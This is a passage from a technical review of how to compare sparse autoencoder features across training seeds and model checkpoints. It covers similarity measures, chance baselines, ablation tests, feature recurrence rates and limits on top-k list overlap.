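Suvorikova and colleagues add an entropy penalty of strength ε, which makes the plan unique and quick to compute but spreads weight over more partners. Its effect is easiest to see when a researcher compares an SAE with an exact copy of itself. If the N features have equal weight and never fire together, each feature sends to its own copy a share of

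1 / (1 + (N − 1) × e^(−2/ε))

For 64 features, this is almost 100 percent at ε = 0.1, 93 percent at 0.3 and 31 percent at 0.6. For 32,768 features, it is 2 percent at ε = 0.3. A setting that suits a small SAE can therefore hide every match in a large one. Suvorikova and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison of the 64-feature SAEs and 0.1 for SAEs with 3,072 or 6,144 features. Computing the matching cost between each SAE and itself checks the penalty directly.

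Each feature contributes part of the total cost, so the plan also shows where two SAEs disagree. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted the features by energy in the larger SAEs, which came from three language models. The strongest features, which together held half of the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 percent of the cost, while the weakest, which together held a tenth, accounted for 28 to 40 percent. A match rate counts every feature equally, so weak features lower it more than they raise an energy-weighted cost.

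### What counts as similar

The pairing rules work with any table of similarities. Decoder cosine compares the directions two features add to the reconstruction, and co-activation compares when and how strongly they fire. Jaccard overlap compares the sets of tokens on which they fire, ignoring strength.

These measures give very different values when a feature splits. The table compares a feature with one of its children, assuming that all the children share the parent's decoder direction and divide the parent's tokens and energy equally.

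| Number of children | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Firing Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

When one autoencoder's feature is split into ten child features in another, each child counts as a perfect match by decoder cosine but as a weak match at best by co-activation or Jaccard overlap.

Decoder cosine and co-activation can disagree even when reconstruction is exact. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two constructions. In the first, every activation lies along one direction g, with a strength z that varies between tokens. An SAE can reconstruct it exactly with two features that both write g, one firing when z is at most 2 and the other when z is above 2. Their decoder cosine is 1, but they never fire together, so their co-activation is 0. In the second, every activation is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂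 are perpendicular. Two features that always fire with strength z, one writing g₁ and the other g₂, also reconstruct it exactly. Their decoder cosine is 0 and their co-activation is 1. If two SAEs both learn the same one of these solutions, comparing the first feature in one SAE with the second feature in the other gives the same disagreement.

#### Effects on the output

A causal measure compares what happens to the model's output when a researcher removes each feature. Let e be the change in output after subtracting the feature's contribution from the activation. The similarity of two features is the average inner product of their changes, divided by the square root of the product of the average squared sizes. If the layers after the SAE act like one fixed matrix M, this splits into two factors:

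causal similarity = co-activation × cos(Md₁, Md₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the decoder directions. Its size therefore cannot exceed the co-activation, and features that never fire together have a causal similarity of 0 even if their directions are identical.

The second factor can differ greatly from the plain decoder cosine. Later layers can send two perpendicular directions to the same output, so the factor is 1 even though the decoder cosine is 0. They can also discard what two nearly parallel directions have in common and keep only the difference. Suvorikova and colleagues give a construction in which directions with a cosine of 0.98 have exactly opposite effects. Real layers are not linear, so the formula is an approximation that works best when the feature's contribution is small.

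Decoder cosine remains the usual choice, partly because it can be computed from the trained weights alone. The other measures depend on the text used for evaluation. With the 64-feature SAEs held fixed, Suvorikova and colleagues found an average transport cost of 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about family. The difference was clear for that model, but three larger models, with ten seeds each, showed no reliable difference.

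The choice of matching criterion also depends on how the lists were ranked. If both runs rank features by differences in activation, matching by co-activation is suitable because two features with proportional activations will have the same standardised score. Features that share only a decoder direction can rank very differently. For lists ranked by attribution, matching features by their effects on the output fits best, but computing these effects for every pair of features would take a lot of computation.

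### The best match among random directions

A feature's best match has a fairly high cosine even when nothing matches, because it is chosen as the highest among thousands of candidates. The chance level depends on how the cosine between a fixed direction in d dimensions and one drawn uniformly at random is distributed. If the fixed direction is the first axis, this cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. For large d it is nearly normal, and the probability that it exceeds t is roughly e^(−dt²/2).

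With N random candidates, the best cosine lies near the value of t that about one candidate exceeds. Setting N × e^(−dt²/2) = 1 gives

t = √(2 ln N / d)

For N = 32,768 and d = 768, the approximation gives 0.16. It slightly overstates the tail, and the true average best cosine is about 0.15. Requiring one-to-one matches lowers the average a little further. Increasing the dictionary size to a million features raises the approximation only to 0.19.

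A cosine of 0.7 is therefore far above what this null can produce, but the chance baseline for PW-MCC is about 0.15, not zero, and it is much higher in low dimensions. Song and colleagues used the same formula to compare learned dictionaries with the true one on synthetic data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. A TopK SAE scored 0.97 and a standard SAE scored 0.63. Two unrelated random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.6, so 0.63 is almost no evidence that the standard SAE recovered the features.

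#### When directions are not random

Real decoder directions are not spread uniformly, so the random null underestimates how high cosines can be by chance. Suppose every direction has a cosine of 0.82 with one common axis and is otherwise random. Any two directions then have an average cosine of 0.82², or 0.67. If the best cosine between their random parts is 0.15, a feature's best match among 32,768 candidates has a cosine of about 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.15 = 0.72. Nearly every feature would therefore have a match above 0.7, even though the features have only the axis in common.

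Language models can have such an axis. Delisle and Tan examined middle layers of ten models and found that 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in activations lay along a single direction. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan ranked the features in a GPT-2 SAE by how much damage their removal did, matched the top 50 by decoder cosine with those of another seed, and removed the dominant direction from both members of each pair. The remaining parts had an average cosine of 0.165, compared with the best random match of 0.14 that the formula gives for their SAEs, which had 3,072 features in 768 dimensions.

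With a training penalty on the size of the SAE's coefficients, the average for the remaining parts rose to 0.831, so these matches did agree outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before computing the cosines is thus a simple way to check whether that direction accounts for a match.

Clusters of similar features cause a different problem. A feature for one word that starts with S might have a cosine above 0.7 with the other SAE's feature for a different S word, because both directions include the general "starts with S" information. If a feature is as close to its neighbours in its own SAE as to its partner in the other, the match shows only that the two features belong to the same cluster.

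A low average cosine across the dictionary does not rule out clusters. Suvorikova and colleagues derive an upper limit on the number of close pairs from the average squared cosine. In a dictionary with many more features than dimensions, this average cannot fall below about 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, the limit would still allow each feature an average of 85 partners at a cosine of 0.7 or more, even if the dictionary were at that minimum.

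### Rare features and firing patterns

The chance level for firing patterns depends on how often the features fire. If two unrelated features each fire on a fraction q of tokens, their expected Jaccard overlap is approximately q/(2 − q), just as for two lists that include each candidate independently with probability q. This is 0.005 for features that fire on 1 percent of tokens and 0.053 for features that fire on 10 percent. Different firing rates also limit the overlap of related features. If one fires on 0.1 percent of tokens and the other on 1 percent, their Jaccard overlap cannot exceed 0.1, even if the rare feature fires only where the common one does.

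A fixed cutoff therefore makes rare features look novel by default. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* calls a feature novel if its highest Jaccard similarity with any feature of an ordinary SAE is below 0.1. Two unrelated features with equal firing rates reach 0.1 on average only if each fires on at least 18 percent of tokens. The SAEs in the study have 4,096 features, of which 64 fire on each token, so the average firing rate is 1.6 percent.

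The study compares firing patterns because decoder cosine would put Expander SAEs at a disadvantage. Each decoder direction in an Expander SAE can use only a few coordinates of the activation, chosen at random before training. A direction that uses seven of 512 coordinates can have a cosine of at most √(7/512), about 0.12, with a direction spread evenly over all 512, whatever the two features represent.

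To separate novelty from rarity, the study drew 20 random sets of tokens for each feature, each the same size as the set the feature fired on, and applied the same cutoff to them. It also compared two ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds. The table gives the share of features without a match.

| Comparison with an ordinary SAE | Observed share novel | Random sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|
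| Expander SAE, 7 coordinates per feature | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Expander SAE, 50 coordinates | 0.68 | close to 1 |
| Expander SAE, 200 coordinates | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Another ordinary SAE | 0.68 | not given |

The 0.68 in the last row is the share of features without a match, not a similarity. Two ordinary SAEs failed to match on about two thirds of their features by this rule, which makes the 0.85 for the most restricted Expander SAE much less striking. Only 3 percent of random token sets had a match, compared with 15 percent of features from the seven-coordinate SAE and 32 percent from the second ordinary SAE. The restriction does seem to change which features the SAE learns, but with 50 coordinates the difference is no larger than between two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds.

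Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Novelty for seven coordinates is 81 percent in the main text but 0.85 in the appendix. The main text also reports that novelty falls to 5.8 percent when features can use all 512 coordinates. But an Expander SAE without the restriction is an ordinary SAE of the kind used for the seed comparison, so its novelty should be about 68 percent. The 5.8 percent probably comes from a different set of reference SAEs, which may also affect the other novelty figures.

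The number of matched features also depends on the cutoff. Of the 4,096 features in one seven-coordinate SAE, 3,424 had a Jaccard below 0.1 and 22 had one above 0.5. The other 650 would count as matched or unmatched depending on where between those values a researcher set the cutoff. The median novel feature fired on about 0.8 percent of tokens, and the median feature above 0.5 fired on 2.5 percent. Rarity alone would produce this pattern. Matching each feature only against others with a similar firing rate, or reporting its Jaccard relative to random sets of the same size, would make rare and common features easier to compare.

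### Testing matches by removing features

Researchers often use similarity scores instead of testing whether two features do the same thing in the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests this directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn an image into one vector per patch. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each SAE. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm on decoder cosines to match each sampled feature with one in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

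For each pair, Li removed one feature's contribution from a layer, ran the later layers and recorded the change δ in the output. Removing the partner gave a second change, δ′. The output error, summed over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training, is

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size barely passes. Even with rescaling, the error is at least 1 minus the squared cosine between the two effects, so a pair can pass only if that cosine is at least 0.87.

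| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Passes among all other pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permutation test: original matches that pass, of 512 | 54 | 230 | 356 |
| Permutation test: permuted matches that pass, of 1,536 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

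For the permutation test, Li sampled 128 features per setting, replaced each one's match with that of another sampled feature for three permutations, and scored the pairs on 500 new images. None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed. Unrelated features therefore do not pass by accident, as they could if every removal changed the output in the same way. The test is less informative about clusters, because two randomly sampled features rarely come from the same cluster. Pairing each feature with its second-nearest neighbour would show whether any similar feature can pass.

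Two other controls changed the second SAE. In one, Li kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed. In the other, Li trained the SAE on random Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations. This control is stricter because it preserves any dominant direction and the dimensions in which the activations vary most. In the two settings where Li tried it, one pair in 5,120 passed.

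No pair with either cosine below 0.7 passed the output test, so the threshold worked well as a minimum requirement. But 11 to 41 percent of the pairs above it also failed, depending on the setting, so a match rate at 0.7 can overstate how many features have a partner with the same effect.

#### Why similar directions can fail

Li also made copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoder rows. Every pair of features had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed. The paired features activated on different parts of the images, much as in the construction by Suvorikova and colleagues.

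The same error can be computed at the layer where the SAE sits, without running the rest of the model. There it equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the co-activation and r is the size of the partner's activations relative to the first feature's. With r = 1 and both c and ρ at 0.95, the error is 0.20. At 0.90 it is already 0.38, and at 0.70 it is 1.02. Removing nothing at all would give an error of 1, so a partner that agrees to 0.7 in both direction and co-activation is no better a substitute than no feature.

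This layer error wrongly predicted the result of the output test for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on encoder and decoder cosines, with thresholds fitted on a separate setting, was wrong for 57 to 86. Li added the layer error after seeing the main results, but it also beat the cosine rule on new images and on a new sample of features. It does not completely replace the output test, since one pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images.

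Splitting explains few of the failures. Li used ridge regression to fit a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each feature's contribution, then removed that sum instead of the single match. The number of pairs that passed rose only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852. If most unmatched features had split into several parts, the sum should have reproduced them much more often. Sharing a region of activation space, as the rarely recurring features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* do, may therefore not be enough to reproduce a particular feature's effect. Li's SAEs came from vision models and used an older design in which up to 552 features fired per patch, so pass rates may differ for TopK SAEs on language models.

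## How many features recur across seeds, and what that allows a top-k overlap to be

Top-k lists from two separately trained SAEs can agree only on features that both SAEs learned. Published estimates of how many features recur range from under 2 percent to more than 80 percent, depending on how researchers trained the SAEs and defined a match.

### Match rates for TopK SAEs

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. One pair of SAEs shared 42 percent of their features under a strict rule that requires the encoder and decoder matches to agree. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent.

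They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35 percent of an SAE's features had no partner in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of recurring in each run, independently, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 percent, would have no partner. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. If 35 percent never recur, the rest must recur in about 65 percent of runs to give an average of 42 percent. As the number of SAEs grew, the share of features without a partner followed a curve that levelled off above zero. This suggests that some features would have no partner however many SAEs were trained, but nine SAEs are few for such an extrapolation.

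*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates the probability of recurrence for each feature. The study trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of GPT-2, the vector that each layer reads and updates. For each feature in one SAE, it counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75 percent. Some 52 percent of features recurred in at least 95 percent of the runs, and 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent of them. (Another table in the paper gives 45 and 8 percent for what appears to be the same setting.)

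The pairing rule does not explain the gap between 75 and 42 percent, because replacing nearest neighbours with the Hungarian algorithm gave almost the same set of matched features (Jaccard overlap 0.978). The encoder requirement could explain more of the gap, because the GPT-2 study compared only decoder directions. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, report both kinds of match for SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 percent of features had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some feature in another run, but only 1.7 percent met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. Part of that drop may come from several features sharing one nearest neighbour.

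### An average similarity of 0.80

Song and colleagues argue that high consistency is achievable. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, and their TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, which is the average cosine similarity under the best one-to-one pairing of features.

The paper's other figures imply that the match rate by decoder cosine, at a threshold of 0.7, is between about 48 and 83 percent. Song and colleagues sorted 16,383 matched pairs into bands by cosine, and 13,640 of them, or 83 percent, were above 0.58, so at most 83 percent can have passed 0.7. The lower limit follows from the overall average of 0.80. Even if all the remaining pairs were at the top of their bands, the pairs above 0.58 would need an average cosine of 0.87 to produce that average. That is possible only if at least 57 percent of them, or about 48 percent of all pairs,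 exceed 0.7.

PW-MCC also gives partial credit to pairs that probably don't represent the same concept. Song and colleagues had a language model explain both features in a pair and rate the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, but those between 0.34 and 0.58 scored 4.1. With 20 rated pairs per band, these scores support a cosine cutoff somewhere above the middle of the scale but are not enough to establish that 0.7 is right.

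The difference in measures explains only part of the gap, because Paulo and Belrose's SAEs also agreed less. In their pair, features whose encoder and decoder matches agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33, so the overall average must be below 0.72, compared with 0.80 for Song and colleagues. Song and colleagues used half as many features and a different part of the network. They also tried several training configurations and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC over three runs, so 0.80 is what a researcher can reach by selecting for consistency rather than an estimate for a typical SAE. However, they trained on only 500 million tokens, which would normally lower the agreement.

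#### The theoretical case for consistency

Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem about exact sparse reconstruction. It covers dictionaries in which no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activation. If two such dictionaries, each with n features, exactly reconstruct a suitable set of k × C(n, k)² examples, they must contain the same directions, up to order and scale. TopK SAEs come closer to these conditions than SAEs without a fixed k.

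The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle, but it doesn't estimate how consistent real SAEs are. The formula requires 940,800 examples for the synthetic data, which has 16 features with three active at a time. Song and colleagues used 50,000, and their TopK SAE still nearly recovered the true dictionary, so the requirement is far from tight. For 16,384 features with 32 active, the formula requires about 10²⁰⁰ examples. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, while the TopK SAEs in the GPT-2 study left about a tenth of the variance unexplained.

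#### What the dispute is about

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are one useful way to divide up activation space rather than a universal list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic division is much more useful if it is reproducible. Otherwise, researchers would have to interpret each new SAE from scratch, and methods that steer or remove a feature assume that the feature is well defined.

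The measurements fit both positions. Most features can recur under favourable settings, but no TopK study of a language model found complete agreement. The practical question is how much reconstruction quality or dictionary size to give up for consistency.

### Training choices that change the match rate

#### Architecture and sparsity

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs, which keep every positive score and use a sparsity penalty, shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did. They suggest that the abrupt cutoff in TopK may give training more ways to settle on different solutions. ReLU SAEs also shared more features than TopK SAEs in the GPT-2 study. The table gives that study's results for SAEs with 16,384 features. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

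| SAE type | Features firing per token | Variance explained | Recur in at most 5% of runs | Recur in at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are more consistent across seeds but reconstruct less accurately. Among TopK SAEs, a larger k improves reconstruction and lowers consistency, and Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at larger k. But the trade-off is not fixed, because JumpReLU SAEs match the reconstruction of TopK SAEs at k = 80 with only a third as many rarely recurring features.

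Song and colleagues found the opposite order for architecture, with TopK SAEs scoring higher than standard ReLU SAEs. They attribute the lower ReLU score to a larger share of features that almost never fire. Such features match poorly and lower the average over the whole dictionary. The ranking may therefore depend on how well researchers tuned each architecture to avoid them.

#### Dictionary size

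Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries had smaller shares of matched features, and they interpret this as a sign that SAEs diverge with scale. Later results are mixed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that increasing the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the share of features that rarely recurred from 22 to 9 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6 to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

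Song and colleagues show one way that extra width can reduce agreement. They trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data with only 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average cosine between two SAEs was only 0.77. The spare features allow several good descriptions of the same data, and each run can learn a different one. Too few features also cause disagreement. SAEs with 80 features for 800 true ones had an average cosine of 0.60 with each other, presumably because each run could represent only part of the data.

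#### Amount of training

Longer training raises agreement but doesn't make it complete. In the GPT-2 study, as the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that rarely recurred fell early and then levelled off at about 8 percent. The share that almost always recurred was still rising slowly.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare SAEs trained on smaller budgets with one trained on 500 million tokens. They use Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. For Gemma-2-2B, the shares of features that matched the 500-million-token SAE were:

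| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch, so the number of firing features can vary between tokens. After 25 million training tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million, but most features still had no strict match. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a top-k list will carry over to another SAE.

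The cause of the low match rates is less clear. Ghosh and colleagues say they used each selected activation once and kept the number of training steps fixed. These can't both be true if the budgets count activations, because at their batch size of 2,048, five million activations last only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for 500 million. The small-budget SAEs may have matched poorly because they trained for fewer steps, not because they saw less varied data.

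These match rates also don't measure how much the seed matters, because the SAEs probably shared a starting point. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. A shared starting point could explain why, for the 5-million-token BatchTopK SAE, matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67 percent of features, while only 2 percent passed the similarity threshold. Features that had moved little from that starting point would still resemble each other in both matrices.

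#### Initial weights and data order

SAEs trained from the same initial weights may not agree if they see the data in a different order. Li trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M in eight runs, six with different initial weights and two with the same initial weights but a different data order. Li compared the runs using attribution graphs, which record how strongly each feature at one layer affects the scores of features at the next, by rewriting one run's graph in terms of another run's features and measuring how much of it was preserved.

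Between runs with different initial weights, the rewritten graph recovered 85 percent of the original's squared size when it could use all the other run's features, but 47 percent when it could use only those that fired on the same token. This restriction lowered recovery by 38 percentage points, compared with 34 between the two runs that shared initial weights, so data order alone caused almost as much loss. The test measures which features fire on a token, so it does not give a match rate for dictionaries, but it suggests that fixing the initial weights would not make SAE results reproducible on new data.

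#### Weight penalties

Jedryszek and Crook tried to improve consistency with an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

Most of this gain comes from a smaller dictionary. At k = 40, the SAE without the penalty had 16,384 live features, and the one with it had 1,699. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, while the number of live features without a partner fell from about 16,000 to 1,100. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would give a similar gain, but they did not test one. Their starting rate is also far below Paulo and Belrose's, so the gain might be smaller for SAEs that already agree better.

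The penalty also changes the chance baseline for a top-k list. Two random lists of 50 share 0.15 features on average when drawn from 16,384 candidates and 1.5 when drawn from 1,699. A study that compares overlap with and without the penalty would need a separate baseline for each.

### Which features recur

Frequently firing features recur more reliably than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while those that fired more than 26,700 times averaged 0.96. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. Their most frequent features had partners in all eight other SAEs and their rarest had none, but many features without a partner fired more often than the typical shared feature.

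The features that recur also contribute most to reconstruction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared removing sets of features that almost always recurred with removing sets four times as large of features that rarely did. The larger sets fired about 1.6 times as often in total, judging by the average firing rates, but removing them affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. This is good evidence that rarely recurring features matter little on average, though one of them could still matter for a particular task.

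The two groups also respond to different kinds of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of explanations of features that rarely recurred, compared with 11 percent for features that almost always recurred. Explanations of the features that almost always recurred more often mentioned phrases and grammatical constructions. A top-k list for a spelling task may therefore contain fewer features with matches in another SAE than a list for a task about grammar or meaning.

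A feature found in only one SAE can still be easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 for detection. The feature it was matched with had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. They chose this example for its contrast, but a significant fraction of the features found in only one SAE had high scores.

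SAE features from untrained models can also get high interpretability scores, but few recur reliably across seeds, as the GPT-2 study found using a copy of the model with random weights. Recurrence is therefore a useful check in addition to interpretability scores.

A researcher with several SAEs can use recurrence to build a better candidate pool. The GPT-2 study pooled features from separate runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features most likely to recur. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had fewer features that rarely recur. Some of its features became less likely to recur during training, so features with lower recurrence may still help reconstruction.

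### The ceiling on Jaccard overlap

Suppose two SAEs each provide a list of k features, and a share s of the features on each list have a one-to-one partner in the other SAE. If the rankings agree perfectly on these features, both lists contain the same sk matched pairs. The remaining (1 − s)k places on each list hold features that the other SAE lacks. The number of shared features is m = sk, so

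J = sk / (2k − sk) = s / (2 − s)

If a fraction s = 0.42 of the features in each list recur in the other run, two top-50 lists can share at most 21 features, which gives a Jaccard index (J) of 0.27. If the fraction differs between the lists, the smaller one determines the maximum. The table applies the formula to published match rates, assuming that the listed features are typical of the whole dictionary.

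| SAEs | Rule for a match | s | Highest J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK (Paulo and Belrose) | encoder and decoder | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, TopK (Paulo and Belrose) | encoder and decoder | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2, TopK (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) | decoder only | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK (Jedryszek and Crook) | encoder and decoder | under 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK with L2 penalty (Jedryszek and Crook) | encoder and decoder | 0.35 | 0.21 |

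RBO has a similar limit, because the agreement at any depth cannot exceed the share of features down to that depth that have partners. If this share is about the same at every depth, RBO cannot exceed s on average.

Listed features are rarely typical of the dictionary, so s should be estimated from the lists themselves. In the GPT-2 study, a top-50 list containing only features that recur in at least 95 percent of runs would have at least 47.5 partners on average, which allows a J of 0.90. A list containing only features that recur in at most 5 percent of runs would have at most 2.5 partners on average, which limits J to about 0.03. Both lists could come from the same SAE, with a dictionary-wide match rate of 75 percent.

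A ranking by differences in mean activation favours features that fire often, so its features probably have more partners than the dictionary as a whole. The match rate of a random list can also differ from the dictionary's by chance. At a match rate of 42 percent, a random list of 50 features has 21 partners on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A list two standard deviations below or above that average has 14 or 28 partners, which limits the overlap to at most 0.16 or 0.39.

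The ceiling applies to one-to-one matches, so the second SAE may still contain the information when the value is low. When Li matched each feature to a weighted combination of features in the other run, the rewritten graph recovered 57 percent of the original, versus 22 percent with one-to-one matching. Only a fifth of decoder directions needed just one feature from the other run.

### Separating missing partners from ranking disagreement

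A low J between two SAEs can arise because the listed features have no partners or because the partners rank too low. To separate the causes, match the whole dictionaries first. Let u be the number of features on the first list that have a partner anywhere in the second SAE, and m the number whose partner is also on the second list. Then

m/k = (u/k) × (m/u)

The first factor is the partner share, and the second is the share of partners that appear in the other list. The table shows two cases with the same overlap, with k = 50 and the same u for both lists.

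| | Rankings disagree | Partners are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Listed features with a partner (u) | 45 | 20 |
| Partners on the other list (m) | 18 | 18 |
| Partner share (u/k) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Share of partners that make the list (m/u) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Jaccard | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Highest possible Jaccard | 0.82 | 0.25 |

More text or a less noisy score might raise the overlap when the rankings disagree. But when features have no partner in the other run, better ranking could add only two more shared features. Any further gain would require SAEs that agree better, or a measure that allows one feature to correspond to several.

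The chance level for m also depends on u. If the second list is k features drawn at random from N candidates, each partner is on it with probability k/N. With 1,000 candidates, the expected m is 2.25 in the first case and 1 in the second. Since features with partners tend to fire more often, shuffling within bands of firing frequency gives a fairer baseline.

The ranks of the partners that miss the second list help explain a low m/u. If most of them are between 51 and 100, a little noise near the cutoff could be responsible. If they are spread through the whole ranking, the two runs disagree about which features matter. Poor matches may also cause some of the disagreement, because two features with a cosine of 0.7 can have quite different scores. In that case, m/u should rise when the researcher counts only closer matches, such as those above 0.9.

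Repeating the ranking on the same SAE with fresh text measures how much overlap noise alone would remove. If two repeats share a fraction a of their features, and noise affects features with and without partners equally, the expected overlap between SAEs is roughly

J ≈ sa / (2 − sa)

With s = 0.42 and a = 0.80, this is 0.20. An observed J of 0.20 would then be no reason to think the two SAEs lead to different rankings of the features they share.

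Another option is to remove every feature without a partner from both SAEs and compare the top 50 of what remains. This tests the ranking alone, but it shrinks the pool, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If 420 of the 1,000 candidates have partners, two random lists of 50 share about 1 feature on average before the removal and 6 after it. Removal also drops any important feature that only one SAE learned, so the result should be reported with the share of features in the original lists that have partners.

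## Comparing feature lists across model checkpoints

When the model changes between two runs, low overlap has three possible causes. The model may have gained or lost features, the SAE may divide similar activations differently, or the same features may have changed rank. Whether a study can separate these causes depends mainly on how it numbers the features at each checkpoint.

A feature can also change without disappearing. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic changes during further training: a feature's direction can rotate, and its length can grow or shrink. Later layers may then read the feature incorrectly unless they change too. Suppose a later layer measures a feature by its dot product with a fixed vector that is initially parallel to the feature's direction. If the feature's direction then rotates by 60 degrees, the measured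 value falls by half, although the feature fires on the same tokens as before. The feature might therefore lose its place in a list ranked by attribution while keeping its place in one ranked by firing pattern.

### Four ways to number the features

The simplest design applies one SAE to every checkpoint, which keeps the feature numbering fixed. But the encoder's directions are also fixed, so a feature that has rotated by 60 degrees gets half its original score, and a TopK rule may then drop it even though the model still has it. The comparison can also miss real turnover, because a feature that the model learned after the checkpoint the SAE was trained on may have no number and so can't enter either list.

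In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on the last checkpoint of Pythia-160M and found that it fitted that checkpoint but failed on early ones. Their dictionaries reconstruct the rows of a model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses a second design, which trains a new SAE at each checkpoint and matches the features afterwards. This gives every checkpoint a dictionary suited to it, but two separately trained SAEs would differ even if the model had not changed.

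The third design starts each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Stecher and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues did this in 2024. Feature numbers carry over from one SAE to the next, but some of the agreement between SAEs comes from their shared starting point. A feature can also keep its number while its meaning drifts over several checkpoints. Each SAE has also had more training than the one before, and that alone could change its features.

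The fourth design is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. For a token with activation x_c at checkpoint c, it computes

f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b), with the sum over all checkpoints

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

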